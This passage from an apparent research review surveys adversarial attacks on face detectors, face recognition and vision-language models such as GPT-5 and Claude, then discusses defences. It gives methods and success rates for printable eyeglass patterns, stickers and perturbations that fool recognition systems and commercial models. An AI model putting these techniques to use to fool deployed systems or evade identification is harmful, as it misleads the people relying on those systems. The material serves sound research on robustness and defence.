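Lowering the threshold to 50% brought back only five more faces, so the attack pushed most scores well below the original threshold. JPEG compression at a typical quality of 75% raised the share of faces found from 0.5% to 5%, and only much stronger compression largely undid the attack. The generator altered 1,000 pictures in 1.21 seconds, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed more than 6,300 seconds. The generator needs access to the detector only during training.

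Yang, Wiliem and colleagues (2018), in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks*, report that existing attacks worked poorly on detectors that find faces in a single pass, especially when a picture contained several faces, because the perturbations for different faces interfere with one another.

All these attacks change the image file. Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, wanted to hide a person from a camera. MTCNN runs three networks in sequence. The first scans shrunken copies of the picture through a 12-by-12-pixel window and marks possible faces, the second discards most of the false ones, and the third refines the rest and locates the eyes, nose and mouth. Such a small window can't capture fine details, which should make the detector hard to fool with a small pattern.

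The attackers targeted the first network because the later ones examine only the faces it proposes. They printed grey patches on an ordinary printer and attached them either to the cheeks or to a surgical mask. They adjusted the pattern to lower the first network's face score over several photographs with different head positions and lighting, at the three image sizes that contributed most to detection. One extra loss term favoured smooth patterns, and another penalised black ink to make the mask look less odd.

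In videos shot at close, medium and long range, MTCNN missed the face much more often with the patches than without them. The paper gives the rates only in a graph. The patches didn't work well on people whose photographs weren't used in the search, so each wearer would probably need their own patches.

Neither study tested a detector from the 2020s. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues already mention a newer detector, RetinaFace, which finds faces in a single stage and scored better on benchmarks. Their own attack targets the first of three networks, so it has no direct equivalent against RetinaFace.

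### Glasses that change who the network sees

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first altered whole faces digitally and fooled a recognition network every time. But those changes averaged only 1.7 brightness levels out of 255, and printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. So the researchers printed patterns on the front of eyeglass frames, which can carry much stronger colours without looking like an attack and cover only about 6.5% of the picture.

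To impersonate person $t$, the attacker looks for the pattern $r$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X} L(x + r,\, t) + \kappa_1\, \mathrm{TV}(r) + \kappa_2\, \mathrm{NPS}(r).$$

$X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker, so the same pattern has to work on all of them. $L$ measures how improbable the target identity is. The search also shifts and turns the frames slightly at every step, much as Expectation over Transformation does. For evasion, the attacker instead makes their own identity less probable.

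The second term, total variation, keeps the pattern smooth, because cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}.$$

A pixel of 0.9 next to two neighbours of 0.1 adds $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.64} \approx 1.13$. If the neighbours were also 0.9, it would add nothing.

The third term, the non-printability score, keeps the pattern to colours that the printer can produce. For each pixel colour $\hat p$, it multiplies the distances to a set $P$ of 30 printable colours:

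$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|.$$

The score multiplies the distances, so one close match is enough to make it low. With only three printable colours at distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the score would be 0.06. If the nearest were at 0.02 instead of 0.3, the score would be 0.004.

Three of the authors wore the glasses. They attacked two networks they had trained to recognise 10 and 143 people, including themselves. Each result below comes from a session of 30 to 50 photographs, and every attack used its own pair of frames. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence also exceeded a threshold.

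| Wearer | People known to the network | Evasion | Person impersonated | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97.22% | Man, 24 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
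| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Evasion worked for every volunteer. Impersonation succeeded 68% of the time on average, or 54% when the threshold was applied, but those averages describe none of the six cases well. An attacker who can choose whom to impersonate would do better than these volunteers, whose targets were chosen at random.

The 80% in the fifth row is for larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture. With normal-sized frames, the network recognised the man in every photograph. He was the only one of the three who had worn glasses in the training pictures, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

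The photographs were taken in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance and keeping a neutral expression. These conditions are closer to those of an entrance check than a street camera. A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), uses neural networks to design the frames and reports that they were more robust and less conspicuous.

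### Patches against ArcFace

The networks in the glasses study classified each face as one of a fixed list of people. ArcFace, a later public network, produces embeddings, so it can compare faces that were not in its training data. Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, attacked it with grey patterns on glasses, the forehead and the nose. They optimized the patterns to raise the cosine similarity between the attacker's embedding and the target's, again with a term that favours smooth patterns.

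Without a patch, each attacker's photographs had a similarity of between 0.65 and 0.70 to the attacker's own stored embedding and less than 0.30 to the target's. The table gives the average similarities with the patches.

| Photographs | Glasses: self | Glasses: target | Forehead: self | Forehead: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, patch added digitally | 0.317 | 0.451 | 0.273 | 0.421 |
| New, printed patch | 0.305 | 0.363 | 0.323 | 0.391 |

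With the printed patches, the target scores slightly higher than the attacker, so a system that names the closest face would choose the target. But the differences, 0.058 and 0.068, are less than twice their standard errors, and the physical tests used only five photographs for the glasses and three for the forehead. A system with a similarity threshold of 0.5 would accept neither identity. The attackers' similarity to themselves drops by a much larger and clearer amount. These results are good evidence that the patches can help an attacker evade recognition, but weak evidence that they can make the attacker pass as the target.

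The nose patch worked digitally but failed when printed, even at a larger size. Pautov and colleagues found that patches generally worked better when they were larger and closer to the eyes. Sketch-like facial features sometimes appeared in the patterns, although the loss had no term for producing them.

### Attacks that use only similarity scores

While the studies above mostly used a network's gradients, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used only its similarity scores in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. Their search starts with a blank forehead patch, tries random soft-edged blobs, and keeps the one that most lowers the person's similarity to their own photographs. It then repeats the process to add another blob. Because a bad early blob can spoil the rest, the search sometimes starts over, but it saves the best patch found so far.

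The whole search takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries to ArcFace. Its success rate on ArcFace was 80.7% when restricted to symmetrical grey patterns. The rate fell to 70.1% with colour allowed and to 65.4% without symmetry, probably because the search had more possibilities to cover with the same number of queries.

The researchers also tried two simple alternatives. This table shows how often the similarity fell below the network's threshold when they added each patch digitally to photographs from LFW, a standard collection of faces:

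| Added to the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

Almost all of the effect on ArcFace comes from the search, but on FaceNet a strip of somebody else's forehead already succeeds two thirds of the time. FaceNet's high transfer rate is therefore partly due to how easily any change to the forehead disturbs the network.

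Ten people then wore printed patches and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of the frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The physical test didn't include a grey rectangle or borrowed forehead for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the optimised pattern contributed. Kaznacheev and colleagues didn't test any commercial services.

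An attacker may not need a special pattern. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used ordinary cartoon-style stickers and searched only for where on the face to place them and at what angle, again using output scores. They first tried every permitted position on 2,000 photographs. The successful positions lay in clusters on about 97% of the faces that a sticker could disguise, so their method tries new positions near those that have already done well. In their best physical test, the sticker fooled the network in 98.46% of the video frames while the wearer's head moved. Together, the two studies suggest that recognition networks depend heavily on a few areas of the face, which an attacker can find by trial and error.

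### Why physical results vary, and how to repeat them

The printer, the curve of the face, the lighting and the camera all affect a printed pattern before it reaches the network, and they differ between laboratories. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers and lists a wide range of printers, cameras and networks. Results also depend on the wearer, as the glasses study showed. Filming each volunteer for longer doesn't make up for having only a few of them, because extra frames of one face don't show how the attack works on other faces.

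Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, proposed testing attacks on simulated heads:

1. Build a three-dimensional model of a face from one photograph, with its shape and surface colouring separate.
2. Add the patch to the colouring, so that it follows the curve of the face.
3. Render the head from different angles, up to 15 degrees up, down or to the side, with light coming from left to right.
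4. Give the rendered pictures to the recognition network and record how often the attack succeeds.

Anyone with the same models can repeat the test exactly, and adding another face takes little work. Yang and colleagues used 200 faces. They also built an attack, Face3DAdv, that searches for a pattern across the simulated views. The attack samples difficult views more often than easy ones, but this changed success rates by at most about two percentage points.

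The table shows impersonation results for glasses designed to fool ArcFace, tested on ArcFace and on another network, CosFace. "All changes" combines changes in head angle and lighting.

| Attack | ArcFace, lighting only | ArcFace, all changes | CosFace, lighting only | CosFace, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one fixed view | 94.81% | 48.45% | 11.33% | 3.05% |
| Made for shifts and turns of a flat picture | 99.29% | 73.73% | 17.67% | 6.78% |
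| Face3DAdv | 99.95% | 84.08% | 47.10% | 19.69% |

The first two attacks on ArcFace look almost equal in a test that varies only the lighting, but they differ by 25 points when the changes are combined. Even Face3DAdv failed four times out of five under the combined changes on a network the glasses weren't made for.

Yang and colleagues checked the simulator against reality with five volunteers wearing 3D-printed glasses. Face3DAdv impersonated the target on CosFace 65% to 72% of the time, depending on whether the angle or the light changed, compared with 42% to 58% for the best earlier attack. The two attacks ranked in the same order in simulation, but Face3DAdv glasses made for CosFace succeeded more often there, 87% to 99% of the time under the same changes. The simulator therefore seems better at ranking attacks than at predicting their success rates.

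### Liveness checks and commercial services

Many systems use liveness checks to test whether the camera sees a living person and not a photograph or a mask. These checks look for blinking or other movement, depth, or skin texture. Someone wearing glasses or a sticker still shows most of these signs, because the face is real and can blink. Wei and colleagues kept their stickers away from the eyes and mouth to avoid hiding these signs.

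In the test with five volunteers, the Face3DAdv glasses passed a commercial liveness check 85.52% of the time, compared with 5.11% for the glasses from the earlier attack. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, which their glasses hardly change.

An attacker has to pass both checks. Under changing light, Face3DAdv fooled the CosFace recognition model 72.40% of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, about 62% of its attempts would pass both checks, compared with 3% for the earlier attack. The two attacks' success rates against recognition alone differed by only 15 percentage points.

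Researchers have also tried attacks on complete products. The survey by Wang, Zhou and colleagues mentions tests on the iPhone 11, the Samsung Galaxy S10 and the payment app Alipay. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues reported impersonating people to a commercial recognition service. None of these results, including the 85.52% for one liveness check in 2022, describes a service as it worked in 2025 or 2026, and companies can replace a recognition model or a liveness check without announcing it.

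### Cloaking photographs for privacy

Some people who want to evade recognition only want to keep strangers from identifying them. Companies have built face search engines using photographs from public websites. Cloaking means slightly altering one's photographs before posting them so that these search engines store misleading embeddings.

In the earlier example, suppose Anna posts only cloaked photographs, and their embedding is (0.28, −0.96). A company collects them under her name. Someone later photographs her in the street wearing nothing unusual, and the embedding of that photograph is (0.80, 0.60). The similarity between the two embeddings is −0.35, so the search doesn't find her. Unlike glasses or stickers, cloaking protects Anna in pictures she has no control over.

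The best-known tool is Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago presented in 2020. They reported that it prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and every time against the commercial services they tested. It still worked more than 80% of the time when the company also had some uncloaked photographs of the person. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2019) instead alters photographs so that detectors miss real faces and report false ones, which spoils them as training data for programs that generate fake faces.

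Radiya-Dixit, Tramèr and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that cloaking offers a false sense of security. Users alter a photograph once, but the alteration has to work against every model that anyone builds afterwards. A company can keep the photographs it has collected and wait for a better encoder. If the new encoder gives Anna's cloaked pictures an embedding close to (0.80, 0.60), the search will find her, and she can't take back the copies. Because the cloaking tools are public, the company can also act sooner by cloaking pictures of its own and training an encoder to match them with the originals. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that both approaches defeated Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey.

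Cloaking takes the user little effort and may work against a company that never updates its model, but it seems unable to provide lasting protection. Attackers usually see a finished defence before they choose their perturbation. With cloaking, the user has to choose the perturbation first, and the company can respond years later.

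## Why do different tasks share the weakness, and when does an attack carry over?

Captioning models, search engines and face matchers produce different outputs, yet small changes to a picture can mislead all of them. The two main explanations are that networks add up many tiny changes to their input and that they learn to rely on faint patterns that people ignore. Neither explanation depends on the kind of output. Whether the same altered picture misleads two models depends largely on how similar their image encoders are.

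### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly over short distances. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by

$$w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If a model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs with weights of size 0.01, changing each input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds only 0.0001 per input, but $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$ in total. With 100 inputs, the total would be 0.01. Random changes of the same size to all 10,000 inputs typically shift the score by only about 0.01. The score could be a word's logit, one number in an embedding or a steering angle.

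The success of single-step attacks supports this explanation, because one step works only if the gradient at the original picture is still roughly right at the altered one. But in the ResNet-50 test described earlier, one step fooled the network on about half the photographs, while ten steps fooled it on nearly all. The network is therefore only roughly linear, even for small changes to the picture.

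Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the unaltered picture's score can also grow with the number of inputs. If every input in the example had a magnitude of 0.5 and the same sign as its weight, the original score would be 50, and a shift of 1 would hardly matter. Linearity explains how a small perturbation can have a large effect, but not why training leaves so many pictures close to a wrong answer.

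### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A classifier learns whatever predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

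$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A texture that measures +0.02 in every cat picture and −0.02 in every dog picture predicts the label perfectly. An attacker who can shift that value by 0.03 can reverse the prediction, so the texture is useful but not robust.

Their key experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

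1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new label at random, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier answer "cat".
3. Store the picture with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set. To a person, almost all the labels now look wrong.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

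On CIFAR-10, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every class received the next class's label, so the visible content consistently suggested a wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the label in normal pictures. This would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same patterns.

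The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations in the random version also carried some robust clues, so that version overstates the effect, though the stricter one appears not to. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but were useless for training a new one, which suggests that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Eric Wallace showed that a new network can learn to classify normal pictures from another network's mistakes, without any perturbation. The original experiment may be a special case of this, in which what one network has learned is transferred to another through the first network's answers. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Their experiment is good evidence that unnoticed predictive patterns cause some of the weakness, but it doesn't show how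 much.

Results from *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fit the idea that training data matters. The surrogate used to make the adversarial pictures and captions was a CLIP model with a vision transformer. When the task was to find a picture's caption, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on a CLIP model with a convolutional network, but only 25% of the time on ALBEF, which has the same type of vision transformer as the surrogate. The two CLIP models had the same training data and objective, which apparently mattered more than the type of network. Changing only the captions succeeded 30% of the time on the second CLIP model and 10% on ALBEF, so part of the gap comes from the text.

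### The same encoder behind different tasks

A large vision-language model answers a question $q$ about a picture $x$ in three stages:

$$\text{answer} = L\big(M(f(x)),\, q\big).$$

The encoder $f$ turns the picture into features, $M$ converts these into a form the language model $L$ can take as input, and $L$ generates the answer. Older captioning and search models also begin with an encoder. A version of the feature-matching attack on captions therefore exists for every task that starts from the same features, and an attacker with a public encoder may have the same one that several products use.

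Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe two conditions for such attacks to transfer. The perturbation must change the output of the victim model's encoder, and that change must alter the final answer. If the first condition held for 80% of pictures and the second for 60% of those, the attack would succeed on 48% of pictures.

The main tests of the GDA attack used a CLIP encoder as the surrogate. LLaVA has a CLIP encoder of the same type, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have other encoders. GDA changed the description enough to count as a success for 55.4% of pictures on LLaVA, 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3. An older attack succeeded on 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%, respectively. These results are what one would expect if a shared encoder helps an attack carry over, although the models also differ in other ways.

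An attack doesn't always carry over between models that share an encoder. In the captioning experiments, perturbations that fooled a classifier often didn't change the captions from a model with a closely related encoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a classifier relies on one summary of the whole picture, while a vision-language model also uses the features of each small patch. When they modified an existing attack with techniques that improve transfer between classifiers, its success rate on LLaVA fell from 41.8% to between 17.6% and 35.6%.

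### From image search to captions and locations

The most direct test of transfer between tasks is to make adversarial pictures for one task and give them to a model that does another. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with their attack SADCA in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, and Liu and colleagues did it with HQA-VLAttack. Both teams used ALBEF as the surrogate and tried to stop it from matching pictures with their captions. They then gave the pictures to BLIP for captioning and to a version of ALBEF further trained for visual grounding, which means finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes.

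CIDEr, the caption score in the table, measures how closely captions match those written by people and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. It can exceed 100. The grounding column shows accuracy on the validation images.

| Attack | Budget | Caption score (CIDEr) | Grounding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 133.3 | 58.5% |
| Co-Attack | 2/255 | 125.5 | 54.3% |
| SGA | 2/255 | 116.0 | 53.6% |
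| DRA | 2/255 | 115.9 | 53.9% |
| HQA-VLAttack | 2/255 | 104.6 | 46.5% |
| SGA | 8/255 | 91.4 | 50.6% |
| DRA | 8/255 | 88.3 | 49.7% |
| SA-AET | 8/255 | 65.7 | 47.4% |
| SADCA | 8/255 | 50.3 | 46.8% |

Every attack affected both captioning and grounding. SADCA lowered BLIP's caption score by 62%, even though BLIP is a different model from the surrogate. But it lowered grounding accuracy by only 20%, on a model derived from the surrogate. An attack that makes a picture look unrelated to its caption may preserve much of the information about where objects are. These attacks are untargeted, so the lower caption scores don't mean an attacker could choose what BLIP writes.

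Captioning can be harder to attack than classification. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn a written instruction into a perturbation without seeing the image it would be applied to. Their untargeted attack succeeded 76.5% of the time on classification, about 60% on matching images with captions, and 19% on captioning. They trained the attack on CLIP models and tested classification and matching on other CLIP models. The captioning test used a different kind of model and its own criterion for success, so the task alone may not explain the low rate.

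### Different models look at different parts of a picture

Zhang and colleagues also compared which patches of a picture matter most to different models. They took the top 20% of patches for each model and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. Two random sets would score about 0.11. CLIP's larger encoder and LLaVA scored 0.112, so their most important patches overlapped no more than expected by chance. Two other encoders, SigLIP and a smaller CLIP, scored 0.095. The patches that CLIP linked to a written description of the picture overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223, but this is still small.

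This may explain why some attacks transfer poorly, since a perturbation that targets the patches one encoder relies on may barely change the patches another relies on. It could also limit transfer between tasks. A caption usually mentions the main objects, so an attack aimed at the caption might not affect the answer to a question about a small sign in the background.

GDA therefore concentrates its changes on the patches linked to the description. This probably helps, but the comparison with other attacks isn't quite even, because GDA's budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture and some pixels can change by more.

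### What helps an attack transfer

An attack carries over better when the surrogate's encoder or training data resembles the target's, and when the perturbation budget is larger. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the caption score under the older attack SGA from 116.0 to 91.4. The attacker must also avoid overfitting the perturbation to the surrogate, a problem that weakened early attacks on commercial models.

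*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines SGA and several similar attacks, which replace a word in the caption, alter the picture, and then go back to the original caption and choose a replacement word again. For SGA, this last step made the altered picture and caption less similar as measured by ALBEF, but lowered the success rate on CLIP from 35.7% to 32.4%. For two other attacks, leaving out the last step made little difference on CLIP.

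Variety during the search reduces this overfitting. SADCA crops, turns and brightens the picture at random, and keeps updating the picture and caption in turn. It also pulls the picture towards captions of unrelated pictures. With $s$ for cosine similarity, $t_m$ for the correct captions and $u_k$ for the unrelated ones, it minimises

$$\sum_m s(x', t_m) - \lambda \sum_k s(x', u_k).$$

The first sum alone only pushes the picture away from its own captions, while the second adds a target to push it towards. Li and colleagues report that each of these additions improved transfer on its own, and that combining them worked best.

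### Are newer models harder to affect?

Ren and colleagues tested OpenAI models with their own attack, SimVLA, which changes the picture by at most 2/255 and replaces one word of its caption. The task was to classify whether the picture and caption matched, and the attack succeeded if the model answered no. The success rate was 72.8% on GPT-4.1 Nano and 72.4% on GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 34.6% on GPT-5 Nano and 49.5% on GPT-5 Mini. They conclude that the GPT-5 models are more robust.

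The test doesn't fully support this. As in the retrieval tests, some of the altered captions may be wrong, which would make "mismatch" the correct answer. The instructions also told the model to overlook small differences, so the attack will succeed less often against a model that applies them more generously, whether or not it has misread the picture. On a smaller sample, the attack succeeded 56.4% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 45.2% against GPT-5.5. The rate was lowest for the tiny GPT-5 Nano, which may only mean that it is worse at noticing when a word doesn't fit. Ren and colleagues give no rates for unaltered pairs, which would help to separate these possibilities.

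Two other studies found no clear difference between older and newer OpenAI models:

| Study | What the attack changes | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Picture and one word | GPT-4.1 Mini: 72.4% | GPT-5 Mini: 49.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Picture and one word | GPT-4o-mini: 79.1% | GPT-5: 78.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Picture only | GPT-4o: 80.0% | GPT-5.4: 81.7% |

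Li and colleagues asked a similar yes-or-no question and did report rates for unaltered pairs. Even without an attack, GPT-5 gave the answer that counts as a successful attack 23.9% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 15.0% of the time. Both of the other studies used a budget of 8/255, so the newer models might be better at resisting very small changes but no better at resisting larger ones. Testing the same models with both budgets would settle this.

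### Why text attacks need a different explanation

The linearity argument fits text poorly, because an attacker can't change every word by a tiny amount. The search for universal triggers uses a linear estimate only as a rough guide, and Jia and Liang's added sentences needed no gradients.

The features explanation fits some text attacks if the patterns don't have to be imperceptible. In the 2017 reading models' training data, a sentence that shared many words with the question usually contained the answer. Models that relied on this clue would make the same mistakes, which would explain why the added sentences transferred so well. But the explanation doesn't account for why the ten common words lowered scores without resembling an answer.

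The retrieval tests showed that when an attack changes both a picture and its caption, the caption change can account for much of the transfer. When Ren and colleagues transferred SimVLA attacks from ALBEF to CLIP, 52.5% succeeded with one word replaced and 93.9% with five, though replacing five words will usually change a short caption's meaning.

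## Which defences hold up in these tasks?

Training on adversarial examples makes image search, captioning and question answering more robust, but the models still make many errors under attack and do worse on unaltered pictures. Certified defences guarantee a correct result against small patches, mainly in classification and object detection. Filters and detectors are easier to add to an existing system, but they are often published without being tested against an adaptive attack. When one face detector was tested this way, 59% of the attacks of one kind got past it.

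### Adversarial training without class labels

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem, with one search inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner search attacks the model by looking for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer search adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered pictures. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking a batch of pictures and then updating the weights.

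The formula needs a correct answer $y$. Image search with hash codes has none, because no particular code is the correct one for a picture. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, therefore replace the label with a "mainstay code" $b_m$, which is close to the codes of relevant pictures and far from those of irrelevant ones. They compute it in essentially the same way as the pharos code used to attack such networks. The loss for an altered picture $x'$ with $K$ bits is

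$$-\frac{1}{K}\, b_m^\top \tanh\big(f_\theta(x')\big).$$

Suppose the mainstay code is $(+1, -1, +1, +1)$ and the network's smoothed outputs for the unaltered picture are $(0.9, -0.8, 0.7, 0.6)$. The loss is $-3.0/4 = -0.75$. An attack that changes the outputs to $(0.2, -0.1, -0.5, 0.4)$ raises the loss to $-0.05$ and flips the third bit. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Two more loss terms keep the outputs close to $\pm 1$ and preserve the network's performance on unaltered pictures.

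The table shows search quality (mean average precision) before and after this training, averaged over four code lengths. Yuan and colleagues used their own attack, which was stronger than two earlier ones. It is untargeted and white-box, with a budget of 8/255.

| Collection | Unaltered queries, before | Unaltered queries, after | Attacked queries, before | Attacked queries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
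| FLICKR-25K | 82.0% | 72.8% | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| NUS-WIDE | 77.5% | 60.8% | 11.9% | 50.3% |
| MSCOCO | 56.8% | 49.6% | 10.8% | 32.0% |

The improvement is large, but performance on unaltered queries falls by nearly 17 points on NUS-WIDE, a loss Yuan and colleagues describe as slight. An earlier defence, ATRDH, scored 66.1% on unaltered NUS-WIDE queries but only 38.7% under the same attack.

Targeted attacks were harder to stop on FLICKR-25K than on NUS-WIDE. The score for the attacker's chosen label fell from 89% to 75% on FLICKR-25K and from 73% to 40% on NUS-WIDE.

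Yuan and colleagues attacked the retrained networks with full knowledge of their weights, which is the minimum for a fair test. They report no attack designed specifically to defeat them, such as one with a different loss. Attacks with a poorly chosen loss have made weak networks look robust before, so the scores under attack are upper limits and don't establish robustness to a fully adaptive attack.

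### One robust encoder for many tasks

Making a shared image encoder robust could protect every model built on it. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues did this for CLIP in *Robust CLIP* (2024). Their training needs neither labels nor captions, because the target for each picture is the embedding that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives it:

$$\min_\phi\; \sum_i\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(x_i+\delta) - \phi_0(x_i) \rVert_2^2.$$

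If the original embedding is $(1, 0)$ and an attack moves it to $(0.2, 0.9)$, the loss is $0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45$. Training adjusts the new encoder $\phi$ until even the worst perturbation it finds moves the embedding much less. A perturbation of zero is also allowed, so unaltered pictures keep nearly their old embeddings when the loss is low. A developer can therefore replace the encoder without retraining the language model that uses its embeddings.

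Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoder in LLaVA. With the ordinary encoder, perturbations of 4/255 reduced LLaVA's scores for captions and answers almost to zero. With the more robust of their two encoders, LLaVA under attack kept about two fifths of its score on unaltered pictures. However, this encoder also lowered the original scores on unaltered pictures, by about a tenth for MSCOCO captions and ordinary questions and about a quarter for questions that require reading text in the picture.

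The attacks used gradients through the whole model, including the new encoder, so the attacker knew the defence. This makes the evidence stronger than for most defences here, though the model still lost more than half its score. The result applies only to small changes, of up to 4/255. Attacks on commercial models usually have a budget of 16/255, and a patch has no such limit.

Later work applies adversarial training to more of the system. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains CLIP on adversarial examples from the start, and uses them again when teaching the vision-language model to follow instructions. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with encoders that have already had large-scale adversarial training. Both papers report higher robustness than Robust CLIP in captioning and question answering.

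Another approach uses less compute and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *TAPT* (2025) adjusts the text prompt for each image as it arrives, but in *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe TAPT as still vulnerable to adversarial patches.

### Cleaning the picture first

Companies that sell access to a model can filter each picture before passing it to the model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested eight such filters against their attack, VISTA. Like M-Attack, VISTA computes its perturbation on surrogate encoders. It also hides parts of the picture, has a model describe what is left, and concentrates the perturbation where hiding something changes the description most.

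The table gives the attack success rate on 50 pictures with a budget of 16/255, using the same similarity threshold of 0.3 as the M-Attack studies.

| Filter | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality settings | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median of neighbouring pixels | 78% | 64% |
| Average of neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

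Averaging works best, probably because it cancels changes that alternate between neighbouring pixels. Changes of +16, −16, +16 and −16 brightness levels in four neighbouring pixels average to zero, but four changes of +16 average to +16. VISTA's perturbations form coherent shapes over large areas, which may explain why so many of them survive. The 56% comes from only 50 pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 70%.

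Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not adapt the attack to the filters. An attacker who expects averaging can apply it to the picture at every step of the search, as Expectation over Transformation does with changes of view, and would probably do better. It is therefore not established how well even the best filter protects against such an attacker.

They also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand to the web versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report that 92% succeeded overall. Whatever processing these products apply evidently doesn't stop the attack. But the 100 pictures may have been unusually effective, because the same version of the attack succeeded on 93%, 81% and 64% of pictures in the main test on these models.

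The main test also shows that a model can seem well defended until someone improves the attack. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack succeeded on only 9% of pictures and another earlier attack on 20%. VISTA succeeded on 64% without querying Claude while making the pictures, and on 70% with 121 queries per picture.

Filters can also damage normal pictures. In Peng and colleagues' tests on the driving model Dolphins, JPEG compression lowered the average score on unaltered scenes from 45.0 to 43.2, and a stronger smoothing method lowered it to 38.2. Both filters also lowered the score under the strongest attack, from 40.9 to 39.3 with compression and to 34.2 with smoothing.

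### Detecting an attack on a driving model

NutVLM, the defence that Peng and colleagues propose, first works out what kind of attack it faces:

1. A network tries to reconstruct each block of the picture. Altered blocks tend to come out worse than normal ones.
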